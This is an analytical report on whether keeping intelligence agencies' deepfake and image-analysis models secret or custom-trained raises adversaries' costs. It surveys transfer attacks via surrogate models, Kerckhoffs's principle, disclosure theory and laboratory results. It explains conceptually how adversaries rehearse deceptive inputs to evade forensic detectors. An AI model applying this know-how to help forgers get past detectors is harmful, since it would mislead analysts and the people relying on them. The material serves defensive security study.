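# Whether secret or custom-trained analytic models raise an adversary's costs

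## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence agencies collect more imagery, video, text and radio signals than their analysts can look at, so they use machine-learning models to sort the material and choose what analysts see first. Some models pick out vehicles in satellite photographs, and others flag forged video. An adversary who wants to mislead the agency must fool both the model and the analyst, and it can practise on its own models first. The agency can make that practice less useful by keeping its model secret, training it on data nobody else holds, replacing it often, or paying for one built from scratch. All of these options cost money, and some reduce capability. It is harder to say how much they raise the adversary's costs.

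Hive (2024), a San Francisco company that sells content-detection software, announced a December 2024 contract to supply the US intelligence community with five models, including detectors for machine-generated audio and face-swapped video. The buyer was the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and the models run offline on the customer's premises. Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive* reports that the contract was worth $2.4 million over two years and that Hive was chosen from 36 candidate firms. Hive also gives the public a free browser extension that checks images, video, text and audio without a login, and its Chrome store listing shows 50,000 users. Hive did not state in its announcement whether the free detector and the government's copies use the same model.

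Suppose a foreign service wants a forged video of a general to reach an agency's analyst marked as authentic. It cannot access the offline machine that runs the agency's model, but it can run versions of the forgery through public detectors and keep those that pass. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described this use of a stand-in model to test inputs before an attack in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security. The testing is very useful if the agency's model resembles the public ones. Otherwise, the service learns little from it and may not realise this.

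### Why a rehearsal can work

The agency's forgery detector is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. Papernot and colleagues write such a model as a function h_θ(x), where x is the input turned into numbers and θ is the model's parameters, also called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts θ until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The agency then keeps θ fixed and runs the model on new material.

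For a detector with two labels, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, reduce the decision to one number. The detector assigns an image x a probability p(x) of being fake, and its operator sets a threshold τ. The margin is

m(x) = logit p(x) − logit τ, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A margin of zero or more means "fake" and a negative margin means "authentic". Images with a margin of zero form the decision boundary.

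A deceptive input is one that somebody has altered so that it falls on the wrong side of this boundary but still looks like the same thing to a person. Researchers usually call it an adversarial example, and they usually study a faint pattern δ, spread over the whole image, that makes m(x + δ) negative without changing any pixel value by more than a small fixed amount ε. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give a similar definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes. They also describe an attack on a commercial phishing detector in which the attackers simply cropped, masked or blurred their images. The term "deceptive input" covers both faint patterns and these cruder edits.

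The target model is the one the defender uses and the adversary wants to deceive. An adversary who holds its internal parameters has white-box access and can calculate directly which changes to an input lower the margin. An adversary without the parameters has only black-box access. One option is then a transfer attack, in which the adversary prepares the input on a surrogate model that they own and can inspect, then uses that input against the target.

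An input made to fool one model can also fool a model the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, explain that classifiers that learn to solve the same problem end up with similar decision boundaries, so an input that crosses one often crosses another. They trained a forensic classifier and made images to fool it, and those images badly degraded the performance of a detector that another group had built. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models trained on data of the same origin may also come to rely on the same cues, including cues no person would notice, though they did not look inside their models to check.

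A surrogate may still differ from its target in architecture (the layout of the network), training data, class balance (how many examples of each label the training set holds) or input processing, and any of these mismatches can keep an attack from transferring. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) objected that many earlier experiments had let attacker and defender share the dataset, the balance and the architecture, which real attackers can rarely count on. They treated each of the three as either matching or not, which gives eight cases, from a full match to no match at all. They point out that a real attacker does not know which case it is in. Secrecy may therefore make the surrogate worse, and it also leaves the adversary unsure how good the surrogate is, so even a successful rehearsal is weak grounds for risking an operation.

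Researchers use the two "box" terms differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows something about the model or its training data, while Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for full knowledge and call partial knowledge grey-box. For simplicity, Alecci and colleagues treat a full match on their three conditions as white-box access, although two models with the same design and the same data can still end up with different weights. For a question about secret models, the useful distinction is whether the attacker has the parameters.

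Black-box also covers two situations. In one, the adversary has query access, meaning it can send inputs to the target and read the answers. In the other, it gets nothing back, which is normally the case when the detector is on a closed network. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, regard transfer attacks as close to realistic threats because they need no access to the target's parameters and only a single application.

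### What an agency can keep secret

An agency can try to hide at least six things about a model in service, and some are much easier for an outsider to guess than others. Cryptographers would ask which of them the system's safety should depend on, a question that goes back to Kerckhoffs's principle.

An adversary cannot realistically guess a modern network's weights, because there are millions of them and their values depend on chance details of a particular training run. The adversary has to steal them, wait for a leak, or learn something about the model from its answers to queries, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction. But a transfer attack doesn't require the weights, only another model that makes mistakes on the same inputs.

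Keeping the architecture secret gives much less protection, because developers tend to pick from a short list of published designs that perform well. Alecci and colleagues note that attacker and defender may use the same architecture simply because both choose the state of the art. An adversary who cannot tell which design the agency chose can train a surrogate model with each likely design.

Training data is harder to judge, because "private" covers several degrees. An outsider cannot reproduce an archive of classified imagery, but can often work out what kind of thing it contains and collect something similar. Even so, Alecci and colleagues found that finding a suitable dataset was a serious obstacle when they tried to test large technology companies' models from outside. Many private collections also have a public part, and Mamede and colleagues tested a case in which the attacker can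 copy only the public part of the target's data. Many image models are also pretrained on a large public collection before they learn from private data. In Mamede and colleagues' tests, transfer was higher when models shared a pretraining regime, so adding private data to a public starting point may hide less than the owner supposes.

Input processing means everything that happens between the sensor and the model: decoding the file, finding the face, cropping, resizing, perhaps compressing again. Any of these steps can damage a finely tuned pattern. An outsider can guess which steps are used more easily than their exact settings, but researchers already prepare inputs to survive a range of plausible settings.

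Defences are less visible from outside, and an adversary cannot detect them without testing the target. The agency may have trained the model on deceptive inputs with their correct labels (adversarial training), or it may average the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. But the adversary can read the same literature as the defender, so it has few candidates to consider. Vassilev and colleagues count only three classes of defence that have held up against strong attacks, all of which reduce accuracy or require more computing.

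Public procurement can reveal which model an agency uses. In September 2026 the US State Department gave Paravision, a face-recognition company, a contract that procurement records describe only as "digital detection/identity assurance". Biometric Update's *US State Department awards Paravision up to $6.5M for digital identity assurance* noted that the records named no product, but inferred from the company's marketing that the purchase might include deepfake detection. Biometric Update's *Paravision confirms passport photo, deepfake detection role in State Department contract* later reported that the company had confirmed this and named the software suite the State Department would use. An adversary who knows the vendor still doesn't know the version or the settings, but does know which product to buy for rehearsal.

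### From commercial to custom

The simplest choice is a commercial model used as sold. An adversary can often buy the same product, directly or through a front company, or try it for free, and then rehearse on something very close to the target.

Putting the same model on an isolated network, as in Hive's contract, doesn't change the model, but it stops outsiders from querying the agency's copy and makes the weights harder to steal from there. Biometric Update reported that Hive had also arranged for other customers to run its models in their own environments, so the agency may not have the only copies outside Hive.

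An adapted model starts as a commercial model or an open-weight one, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download. The agency or a contractor then configures it for the task or fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training on the agency's own examples. Vendors sell something similar alongside their finished products. *The AI “Antivirus” for Generated Content* (Guo, 2025), a slide deck by Hive's chief executive, lists "Custom AI model training" next to a range of ready-made detectors. Sales material uses "custom" loosely, and a model sold under that name is still an adapted model if it starts from the vendor's existing parameters.

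A custom model, in the strict sense, is one trained from scratch for a single government user, usually on private data. Work at Syracuse University comes fairly close to this. According to Military Times' *ROTC students are helping the military defend against AI deepfakes* (2025), a laboratory there began with an $830,958 subcontract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and now has more than 20 tools for making and detecting forgeries. Its staff would not say which part of the Defense Department they support. One officer cadet is training a detector on videos of himself so that it can tell him from an impostor using his face on a video call.

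A model's place in this range doesn't determine how secret it is. DARPA paid for forensic detectors under two programmes that began in 2016 and 2020, and its *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) describes many of the resulting tools as available in an open-source repository. DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog* gives the training data for some of them, the published design for others, and in many cases the licence, so an adversary doesn't have to guess these details. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that DARPA has since hired a contractor to take the technology to market. The government published these tools on purpose, but a custom model that it means to keep hidden can still leak through an insider, a supplier or a break-in. An agency that buys an ordinary commercial detector and fine-tunes it in secret might well keep its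 model better hidden than an agency that commissions a custom one.

### Measuring what the adversary pays

Adversary cost is the data, computing, expertise, time and failed attempts an adversary needs, and the risk of exposure it must accept, to reach a given success rate. If C(s) is the lowest cost at which a share s of its deceptive inputs work, the value of a secret is C(s) with the secret minus C(s) without it. Mamede et al. and Alecci et al. instead use a fixed set of attacks, vary the relation between surrogate and target, and record how the success rate changes. A drop in that rate does not measure how much more it would cost the adversary to reach the original rate.

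Mamede and colleagues define the success rate as the share of initially detected forgeries that the target passes as authentic after they are altered. If a detector catches 60 of 100 forgeries and alteration gets 30 of those 60 past it, the success rate is 50 per cent. But 70 forgeries reach the analyst, because the detector had already missed 40. The success rate also depends on the surrogate. An average over many surrogates understates the threat, since a competent adversary does not pick its surrogate blindly. The researchers therefore also report an oracle figure, which counts an image as a success if any version from a pool of surrogates gets through. This figure was several times higher than the average, but it overstates the threat because the adversary would need answers from the target to know which version to send.

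A common alternative is to measure the size of the change needed to fool the model. In the deepfake tests just described, no colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, a limit meant to keep the alteration hard to see. But the size of a change is a poor measure of effort. Cropping a picture counts as an enormous change, yet it takes a second, and an adversary can ignore the limit if no person will inspect the material closely.

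The number of surrogates an adversary has to train is a closer measure of real expense. But it leaves out the data, which may be the most expensive part, and it treats the tenth surrogate as if it cost as much as the first, even though both can use the same examples and code. Published work lowers the expense further. Mamede and colleagues, for example, trained 60 detectors and then released the configurations and evaluation code.

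The number of attempts against the target is perhaps the most informative measure, and the one that depends most on circumstances. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the adversary should expect (1 − p)/p failures before its first success, which is one failure when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.1. Nine failures hardly matter when the adversary uploads files anonymously to a website, but when a double agent hands over documents in person, the second failure may end the operation. Assuming independence also favors the adversary, because whatever gave away the first forgery may give away the next. The significance of a query count depends on circumstances too. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is easy to achieve against a public service but impossible against a closed network that sends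 nothing back.

None of the four measures shows whether the adversary can regain its lost success, or how much effort that would take. A cost is meaningful if the adversary cannot easily reverse the loss. Suppose an unfamiliar architecture cuts an adversary's success rate from 60 per cent to 20, and training surrogates on four more published designs restores it to 55. Secrecy has then added about four training runs to the adversary's work, which would be a negligible burden for a state intelligence service but might be a noticeable one for a small group. If the same fall came from imagery that only the agency's own satellites can collect, the adversary would need comparable satellites or would have to steal the imagery. The cost also depends on how often the adversary must repeat the work, since a surrogate that is expensive to train may remain useful for years if the agency never replaces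 its model.

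## What Kerckhoffs's principle does and does not say about secret models

Critics of secret models often appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. The principle is narrower than the slogan "no security through obscurity", which people often use to summarize it. Under the principle, designers should put all the secrecy into a key, but most machine-learning models have nothing that works like one.

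### The rule and the reasons for it

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in which the Dutch linguist listed six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders would use among themselves for an unlimited time. Nobody disputed that the cipher had to work over the telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use. Officers disputed the other three requirements: the cipher had to be unbreakable in practice, even if not in mathematical theory; it must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm; and its users had to be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

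Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines that officers needed to apply a cipher, as distinct from hiding the key. He wrote that if too many people hold a codebook, the army may lose it in any engagement that one of them takes part in, even if no clerk takes bribes. He thought this risk was reason enough to condemn the codebook that the French army was then using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

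Kerckhoffs exempted brief exchanges of letters between a few people from his requirements, because he thought many ingenious arrangements would do for them. His objection to secrecy therefore grows as more people hold the secret and as they must keep it longer. A detector that runs on two isolated machines for one operation is close to the case he exempted, unlike a model that an agency installs in dozens of offices for five years.

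Some officers argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher need only last that long, and that the army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer. An enemy who has broken one dispatch can immediately read every other dispatch in the same key. He agreed that users must be able to change the key, but he called this a deceptive advantage and warned against counting on it during a long campaign. Replacing a model is harder than changing a key, so his warning applies even more strongly to an agency that plans to stay ahead of adversaries' rehearsal by retraining its model often.

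In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon put the rule into mathematical form. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defined a secrecy system as a set of transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ. The sender turns a message M into a cryptogram

E = TᵢM,

where the index i is the key, which the sender draws with probability pᵢ. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole set of transformations and the probabilities, but not which i the sender drew. All the protection comes from the other transformations that the sender might have chosen.

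Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system being used. He expected readers to object that real codebreakers often do not, and replied that his definition of a secrecy system already covers much of that ignorance. A codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can give each type a probability and treat the type as part of the key. Shannon also called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually.

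Modern cryptographers state the rule more strictly. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* defines it as requiring that security depend only on the choice of keys, with everything else treated as public knowledge. Even this version allows a designer to keep a system secret, as long as the system would remain secure if its design became public.

### What could serve as a model's key

A good key is random, so an enemy cannot work it out from the designer's habits. It is also small. Shannon wanted keys as small as possible because people must send them by a route nobody can intercept and sometimes memorise them. Users can quickly replace a lost key. Most importantly, knowing the system is of little use to an enemy who doesn't have the key.

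The weights look like the best candidate for a model's equivalent of a cryptographic key, but they are large, every machine that runs the model holds a copy, and replacing them takes another training run. More importantly, a transfer attack works without them. If an agency retrains the same design on the same data from a new random starting point, every weight changes. But the new model will probably share many of the old one's mistakes, so an input that fooled the old model may well fool the new one. Hiding the weights is still worthwhile because it prevents white-box attacks, but it doesn't give the assurance that hiding a cryptographic key does.

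A secret can be very large and still offer little protection. The simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, far too many to try one after another. Yet Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of an English cryptogram are usually enough to determine a single solution. Kerckhoffs demonstrated how to break such a cipher using French text, where by his count about one letter in five is an E. The most common symbol in the cryptogram usually stands for E, and the codebreaker uses it to work out the short words and then the rest. This works because the regularities of the language remain when the key changes. A transfer attack similarly relies on shared mistakes that remain when the weights change.

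An unknown architecture counts as part of a key under Shannon's broad definition, but only a tiny part. If the agency chose at random among eight plausible published designs, the secret amounts to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and an adversary can train all eight. If the agency is known to favour one design, the secret amounts to fewer than 3 bits.

Private training data is harder to classify as design or key. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that computer security usually separates a system's design from the private data inside it. In machine learning, the training data largely determines how the system behaves, so this separation breaks down. An agency's archive of radar images is neither a design it could safely reveal nor a key it could replace. If someone copies ten years of images, the agency cannot collect a different ten years. But an adversary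 without the archive may be unable to build a good surrogate model, and hiding the weights cannot provide that protection. How much the archive protects depends on whether models trained on different data make different mistakes, which only experiments can settle.

Some researchers have given models a true key, a small random value that changes how the model processes its input. Kerckhoffs's test applies directly to these defences, since evaluators can reveal everything except the key and see whether attacks still work.

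### Arguments about hiding the design

Most of what an agency can hide about a model is therefore not a key, and by Kerckhoffs's rule the agency should not rely on hiding it. The rule leaves open whether hiding it adds some protection. Hall and colleagues, who argue for openness, accept that it can. If a designer builds in the best known protections and then conceals how the system works, attackers must do extra work to find out. They object to making concealment the main protection, because this is risky and breeds false confidence, and they think secrecy has side effects that tend to weaken the design over time.

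Kerckhoffs gave an example of this false confidence. During the Russo-Turkish war, the French war ministry received a coded telegram from a military attaché while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to decipher the message without it. The officer succeeded in a few hours, and the ministry learned by accident that the cipher it trusted was weak. An agency that has never had a capable attacker test its model may have the same false confidence in it.

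Outsiders can find such faults earlier. Hall and colleagues describe how companies and governments once felt free to use or publish sensitive records after removing the names. In the 2000s researchers identified some of the people in datasets that AOL and Netflix had released. Organisations took the danger seriously only after seeing these attacks succeed, and now appear more reluctant to publish such data. It seems unlikely that the owners would have reached the same conclusion by themselves, since they had good reason to believe that their method worked.

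Outside review is most useful to a defender who can act on it. A software company can often repair a reported bug, but there may be no comparable repair for a classifier that misreads altered images. Carlini, in *Why I attack*, argues that the harder a flaw is to patch, the stronger the case for publishing it immediately, because privately warning people who cannot fix it does no good. This is persuasive for a product that the public uses, since users can at least stop trusting it. But an agency can tell its own analysts to stop trusting a model without telling anyone else, so the argument gives it a good reason to look for attacks on its models but a much weaker reason to publish them.

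Disclosure also has a drawback that Hall and colleagues consider peculiar to AI. Developers often train and judge a model by a numerical measure that stands in for what they really want, and people who know the measure can game it. Hall and colleagues find no good parallel in computer security, where releasing a system's details does not in itself make the system less useful for its purpose. A model that ranks intercepted material for analysts can be gamed in this way. An adversary who knows what raises the score can write messages that stay near the bottom of the queue, or fill the top with worthless ones.

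These arguments conflict, and the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each applies. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, compared "no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" and asked how disclosure could both improve and harm security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer, which depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it improves the defence. Swire expects disclosure to help defenders a lot and attackers little for open-source software, and the reverse for military secrets. Both effects can be large, as when companies warn one another about an attack in progress, or small, as when the facts are already public.

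How much secrecy helps a defence depends largely on how often attackers can try to break it. A hidden defence is most useful against the first attack and becomes less useful as attackers probe it and learn. Swire thought this explained why computer experts distrust secrecy and soldiers do not. Attackers can easily try a firewall or a mass-market program again and again, whereas an army attacking a base may get only one chance.

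The security specialist Dave Aitel disputed an example in which a program freezes up when somebody attacks it, objecting that attackers can run a program as many times as they need. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) reproduces the objection along with Swire's reply, which was that this fails when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access. A model on an agency's closed network is a very clear case of Swire's exception. But an adversary with a surrogate model can attack the surrogate as often as it likes, which restores much of what Aitel described. If the agency uses a commercial detector that the adversary can also buy, the two programs are nearly the same and Aitel is right, but if nothing the adversary can build behaves like the agency's model, every attempt is close to a first attack and Swire is right. Applying Swire's model therefore requires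 knowing how well attacks transfer from the surrogate to the agency's model.

Swire made a similar concession at the time, agreeing in a comment on Adam Shostack's blog that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. He thought surveillance was the one clear case for secrecy, since everything there depends on hiding sources and methods. He also took up Shostack's point that attackers may need only adequate information, particularly if they can keep trying until something works. A surrogate used for rehearsal can therefore be good enough even if it is a poor copy of the target.

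An intelligence agency meets several of the conditions under which Swire favoured secrecy. According to Cybersecurity Wiki, these include a reliable way to identify the defenders and a hierarchy that can put better defences in place. An agency clears its staff and can order every office to install an update. A closed network also limits what the adversary learns from each attempt, although the agency's later behaviour may show that it believed a forgery.

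Whether disclosure helps also depends on what the agency bought. Swire found that disclosure does more good when many third parties use a system and nobody can warn only the friendly ones. A commercial detector fits that description fairly well. Its other customers benefit when a researcher publishes a flaw, and the agency has no authority to make them update. A vendor may also keep quiet for competitive reasons, which Swire's follow-up paper separates from security reasons, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A company that hides its methods from rivals still sells the finished product, so the agency should not count on the vendor's silence to keep an adversary from rehearsing against it.

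An agency is least likely to meet the condition that it has little to learn from outsiders. It can hire cleared testers, but they are few compared with the researchers who attack published defences to advance their careers. A sensible compromise is to take the method from the open literature, where many people have tried to break it, and keep the particular model, data and settings private. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the agency also prepares for the private part to leak.

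### A game about disclosure

None of this establishes how much a given secret is worth. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) quantify the value of one very small secret, whether the target model is defended (built to resist deceptive inputs). They collected 92 undefended and 89 defended image classifiers and nine published attack methods. Some of the classifiers sort small pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the others sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000. The attacker prepares inputs on a defended or an undefended surrogate model and sends no queries to the target.

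Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks from undefended surrogates raised the error rate of undefended targets by 71.4 percentage points on average, compared with 19.3 for attacks from defended surrogates. Against defended targets, defended surrogates raised the error rate by 8.1 points and undefended ones by 2.5. The ImageNet results had the same pattern on a smaller scale. Fenaux and colleagues also found that the surrogate did not need the same defence as the target and, in the fuller version of the paper, that the surrogate's own robustness hardly mattered.

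An attacker who knows whether the target is defended can choose the matching surrogate, so one might expect a defender to gain a lot by hiding it. Fenaux and colleagues tested this by treating their measurements as the payoffs of a game. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of images that the target gets wrong under attack, including those it would have got wrong anyway. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs are:

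| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the attacker knows the defender's choice, it will use an undefended surrogate against an undefended target, causing an error rate of 58.16 per cent, and a defended surrogate against a defended target, causing an error rate of 36.41 per cent. The defender therefore uses the defended model.

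Now suppose that the defender can hide its choice, and that it uses the undefended model with probability q. The attacker expects

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) from an undefended surrogate, and

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) from a defended one.

The attacker will choose whichever error rate is larger, so the defender does best by making the two equal. That gives 23.32q = 6.40(1 − q), so q = 6.40/29.72 ≈ 0.2153, and the error rate on either line is 36.07 per cent. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use an undefended surrogate with probability 1.57/29.72 ≈ 0.0528. At these probabilities neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Concealment lowers the error rate from 36.41 to 36.07 per cent, or about three fewer errors per thousand images.

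The other attacks gave similar results. Across the nine attack methods and two datasets, concealment helped the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose the best of the nine methods as well as the surrogate, concealment helped the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

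The gain is small because the attacker can predict what the defender will probably do. An undefended model does so badly against a matching attack that the defender can use it only about one time in five. The attacker knows this and nearly always prepares for a defended target. When the defender uses the undefended model, the attacker has the wrong surrogate but loses only 36.41 − 34.84 = 1.57 points. The benefit of concealment is this loss multiplied by how often it happens, 1.57 × 0.2153 ≈ 0.34 points.

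The experiment would have overstated the value of concealment if it had restricted the attacker to an undefended surrogate. A defended target's error rate would have been 30.01 per cent, and concealment would have seemed to be worth 6.40 points, about nineteen times its value in the game. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of transfer attacks had restricted attackers in this way. Once attackers could choose a defended surrogate, the best attack added 3.73 times as many errors on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as many on ImageNet. A test of any secret can overstate its value in the same way if the attacker does not adapt to what the defender is likely to be hiding.

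Even 0.34 points overstates how much this secret hinders a deceiver. On ImageNet, the undefended models misclassify 24.22 per cent of unaltered images and the defended models misclassify 28.34 per cent. Subtracting these ordinary errors changes the top row of the table to 33.94 and 1.67, and the bottom row to 10.62 and 8.07. The defended model is then the better choice whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender has no reason to mix models and gains nothing by hiding its choice. In the original game, the defender gained because secrecy let it sometimes use a more accurate but more fragile model without the attacker exploiting it. An agency might like that, but it doesn't make deception any harder. After the same subtraction across all nine attacks, concealment helps the defender in only four of the 18 cases, by at most about 0.27 points.

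Fenaux and colleagues conclude that obscurity about a model's defences can benefit the defender. That is true of their game, but there the defender hides something much closer to a key than to a design. The defender chooses between two models at random, and only the outcome of that draw has to stay secret. Even if the attacker knows both models and the exact odds, the defender still gets 36.07 per cent, because it chose odds that the attacker cannot exploit. In the version without concealment, the defender loses because the rules make it settle on one model. Shannon had already described this arrangement for ciphers, where a sender's random choice between two systems is part of the key. Here the key is a single draw at odds of about four to one, which amounts to roughly three-quarters of a bit.

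A simple calculation shows what a bigger key would need. Suppose an agency has n versions of a model, all equally good, and picks one at random. A deceptive input succeeds at rate s against the version that the adversary prepared it for and at rate t against any other. The average success rate is then

t + (s − t)/n.

If s is 60 per cent and t is 10 per cent, going from two versions to ten cuts the average from 35 per cent to 15. If t is 50 per cent, the same increase cuts it only from 55 to 51. Extra versions are worth adding when attacks that succeed against one fail against the others, but an adversary can reduce this benefit by preparing a single input against several versions at once. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing defences with different weaknesses would yield much larger gains than they measured, but they did not test such a mixture.

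The game also leaves out most of what an agency would want to hide. Neither side has a secret key beyond the draw. The attacker faces a range of architectures whether or not the defender reveals its choice, so the results don't measure the value of hiding the architecture. The game also ignores the effort of training a second surrogate or maintaining a second model, and the risk that a failed attempt exposes the attacker. Most importantly, Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the target's training data, which they describe as typically public. With public data, the attacker can prepare for either of two models by building a surrogate of each kind. An adversary who lacks the agency's imagery cannot do this. Its loss could be far greater than a third of a percentage point, or close to nothing if a surrogate trained on public images makes the same mistakes as the target.

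## Laboratory tests of unknown architectures and private training data

In the disclosure game, the attacker could train surrogates on the target's data. An adversary facing an intelligence agency usually can't, and may not know the agency's architecture either. Researchers have run well over 100,000 tests in which the attacker lacked the training data, knowledge of the architecture, or both. Attacks usually work less well under those conditions, but they seldom fail completely, for reasons that simple geometry explains.

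### Why an attack on one model works on another

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. An attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the input image to raise the loss. The most efficient small alteration follows the gradient, which lists for each pixel how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The length of the gradient measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in that image.

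An attacker without white-box access has to follow the surrogate's gradient instead. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much effect this loses. A small change of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A white-box attacker always has a cosine of 1.

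A two-pixel image illustrates this. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A white-box attacker who makes a change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. An attacker using a surrogate whose gradient is (4, 3) raises it by 0.48, almost as much, because the cosine between the two gradients is 24/25 = 0.96. If the surrogate's gradient is (5, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss rises by 0.3. If it is (4, −3), the gradients are at right angles and the attack does not raise the loss.

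The formula is most accurate for small changes and smooth models. Demontis and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained the target models on 5,900 images and the surrogate models on 5,900 different ones. The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the closer a transfer attack between them came to matching a white-box attack.

A defender can reduce either the length of the model's gradients or the cosine. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, smoother versions of a given kind of model have shorter gradients and make fewer errors under attack. An agency can use such a version without keeping anything secret, and it helps even if an adversary has stolen the model. Hiding a model can help only by lowering the cosine.

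How small could secrecy make the cosine? A simplified model gives a rough idea, though it goes beyond anything Demontis and colleagues tested. Let every model's gradient be the sum of two parts: a shared part of squared length a, which is the same in every model trained for the task, and a private part of squared length b, which is independent from one model to the next. An image has so many pixels that independent directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the private parts of two models hardly ever help the attacker. An adversary who averages the gradients of K surrogates keeps all of the shared part and shrinks the squared length of the private part to b/K. The cosine with the target is then

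cos θ = a / (√(a + b/K) · √(a + b)).

When the two parts are equal (a = b = 1), one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.50, ten give 0.67, and no number of surrogates gives more than 0.71. Other splits give the following cosines:

| Shared part, a/(a + b) | 1 surrogate | 10 surrogates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

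Extra surrogates remove the adversary's own noise, but they cannot capture what is private to the target. The benefit of adding more also shrinks quickly. With an even split, the first ten get the adversary 95 per cent of the way to the limit.

A custom model therefore helps only as far as it makes the private part a larger share of the gradient, and to do this it has to rely less on the cues that outsiders' models also use. Multiplying the cosine by the length of the target's gradient gives a rise in loss of ε · a/√(a + b/K), where b now comes only from the surrogates because the target's own private part cancels out. If an agency's model learns all the usual cues and some secret ones as well, its cosine with the surrogates falls, but its gradient gets longer and the transfer attack does as much damage as before. Relying less on the shared cues is hard because some of them, such as the shape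 of a gun barrel, are good evidence, and a model that ignored them would be less accurate.

Private data can also hurt the adversary because surrogates trained on the same public pictures will share quirks, and averaging doesn't remove a quirk that every surrogate has. In the even split, if half of the surrogates' private part is common to all of them, the limit drops from 0.71 to 0.58.

A cosine does not measure how often an attack succeeds, because the target makes an error only if the altered input crosses its decision boundary, and an adversary can compensate for a low cosine with a larger alteration. If the limit falls from 0.71 to 0.32, the alteration must be about 2.2 times as large. One effect of the agency's secrecy is therefore to make the alteration more visible, which hinders the adversary only if someone looks at the picture.

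### Architecture

The 2023 experiment by Alecci and colleagues is still the fullest test of what happens when the adversary guesses wrong. Its eight cases, called DUMB (Dataset soUrces, Model architecture and Balance), cover every combination of match and mismatch in those three factors between the adversary's model and the target. The researchers used three two-label tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google, and kept 10,000 from each after cleaning. They then made training sets with four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, and fine-tuned three well-known architectures, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11.

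That gave 24 models for each task. Alecci and colleagues used every model as a surrogate against every model as a target, with seven published attacks. They also tried six simple edits, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square. They ran 12,960 tests in all. The success rate was the share of correctly classified pictures that the model got wrong after they were altered.

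Architecture made the biggest difference. All seven attacks did better in the four cases where surrogate and target had the same architecture, and they almost failed in the other four. The best attack was the only one designed to transfer, and its success rate at telling men from women came close to 100 per cent in four of the eight cases. Those were probably the four with matching architectures. If so, in two of them one model was trained on Bing pictures and the other on Google pictures, and the difference in source gave almost no protection.

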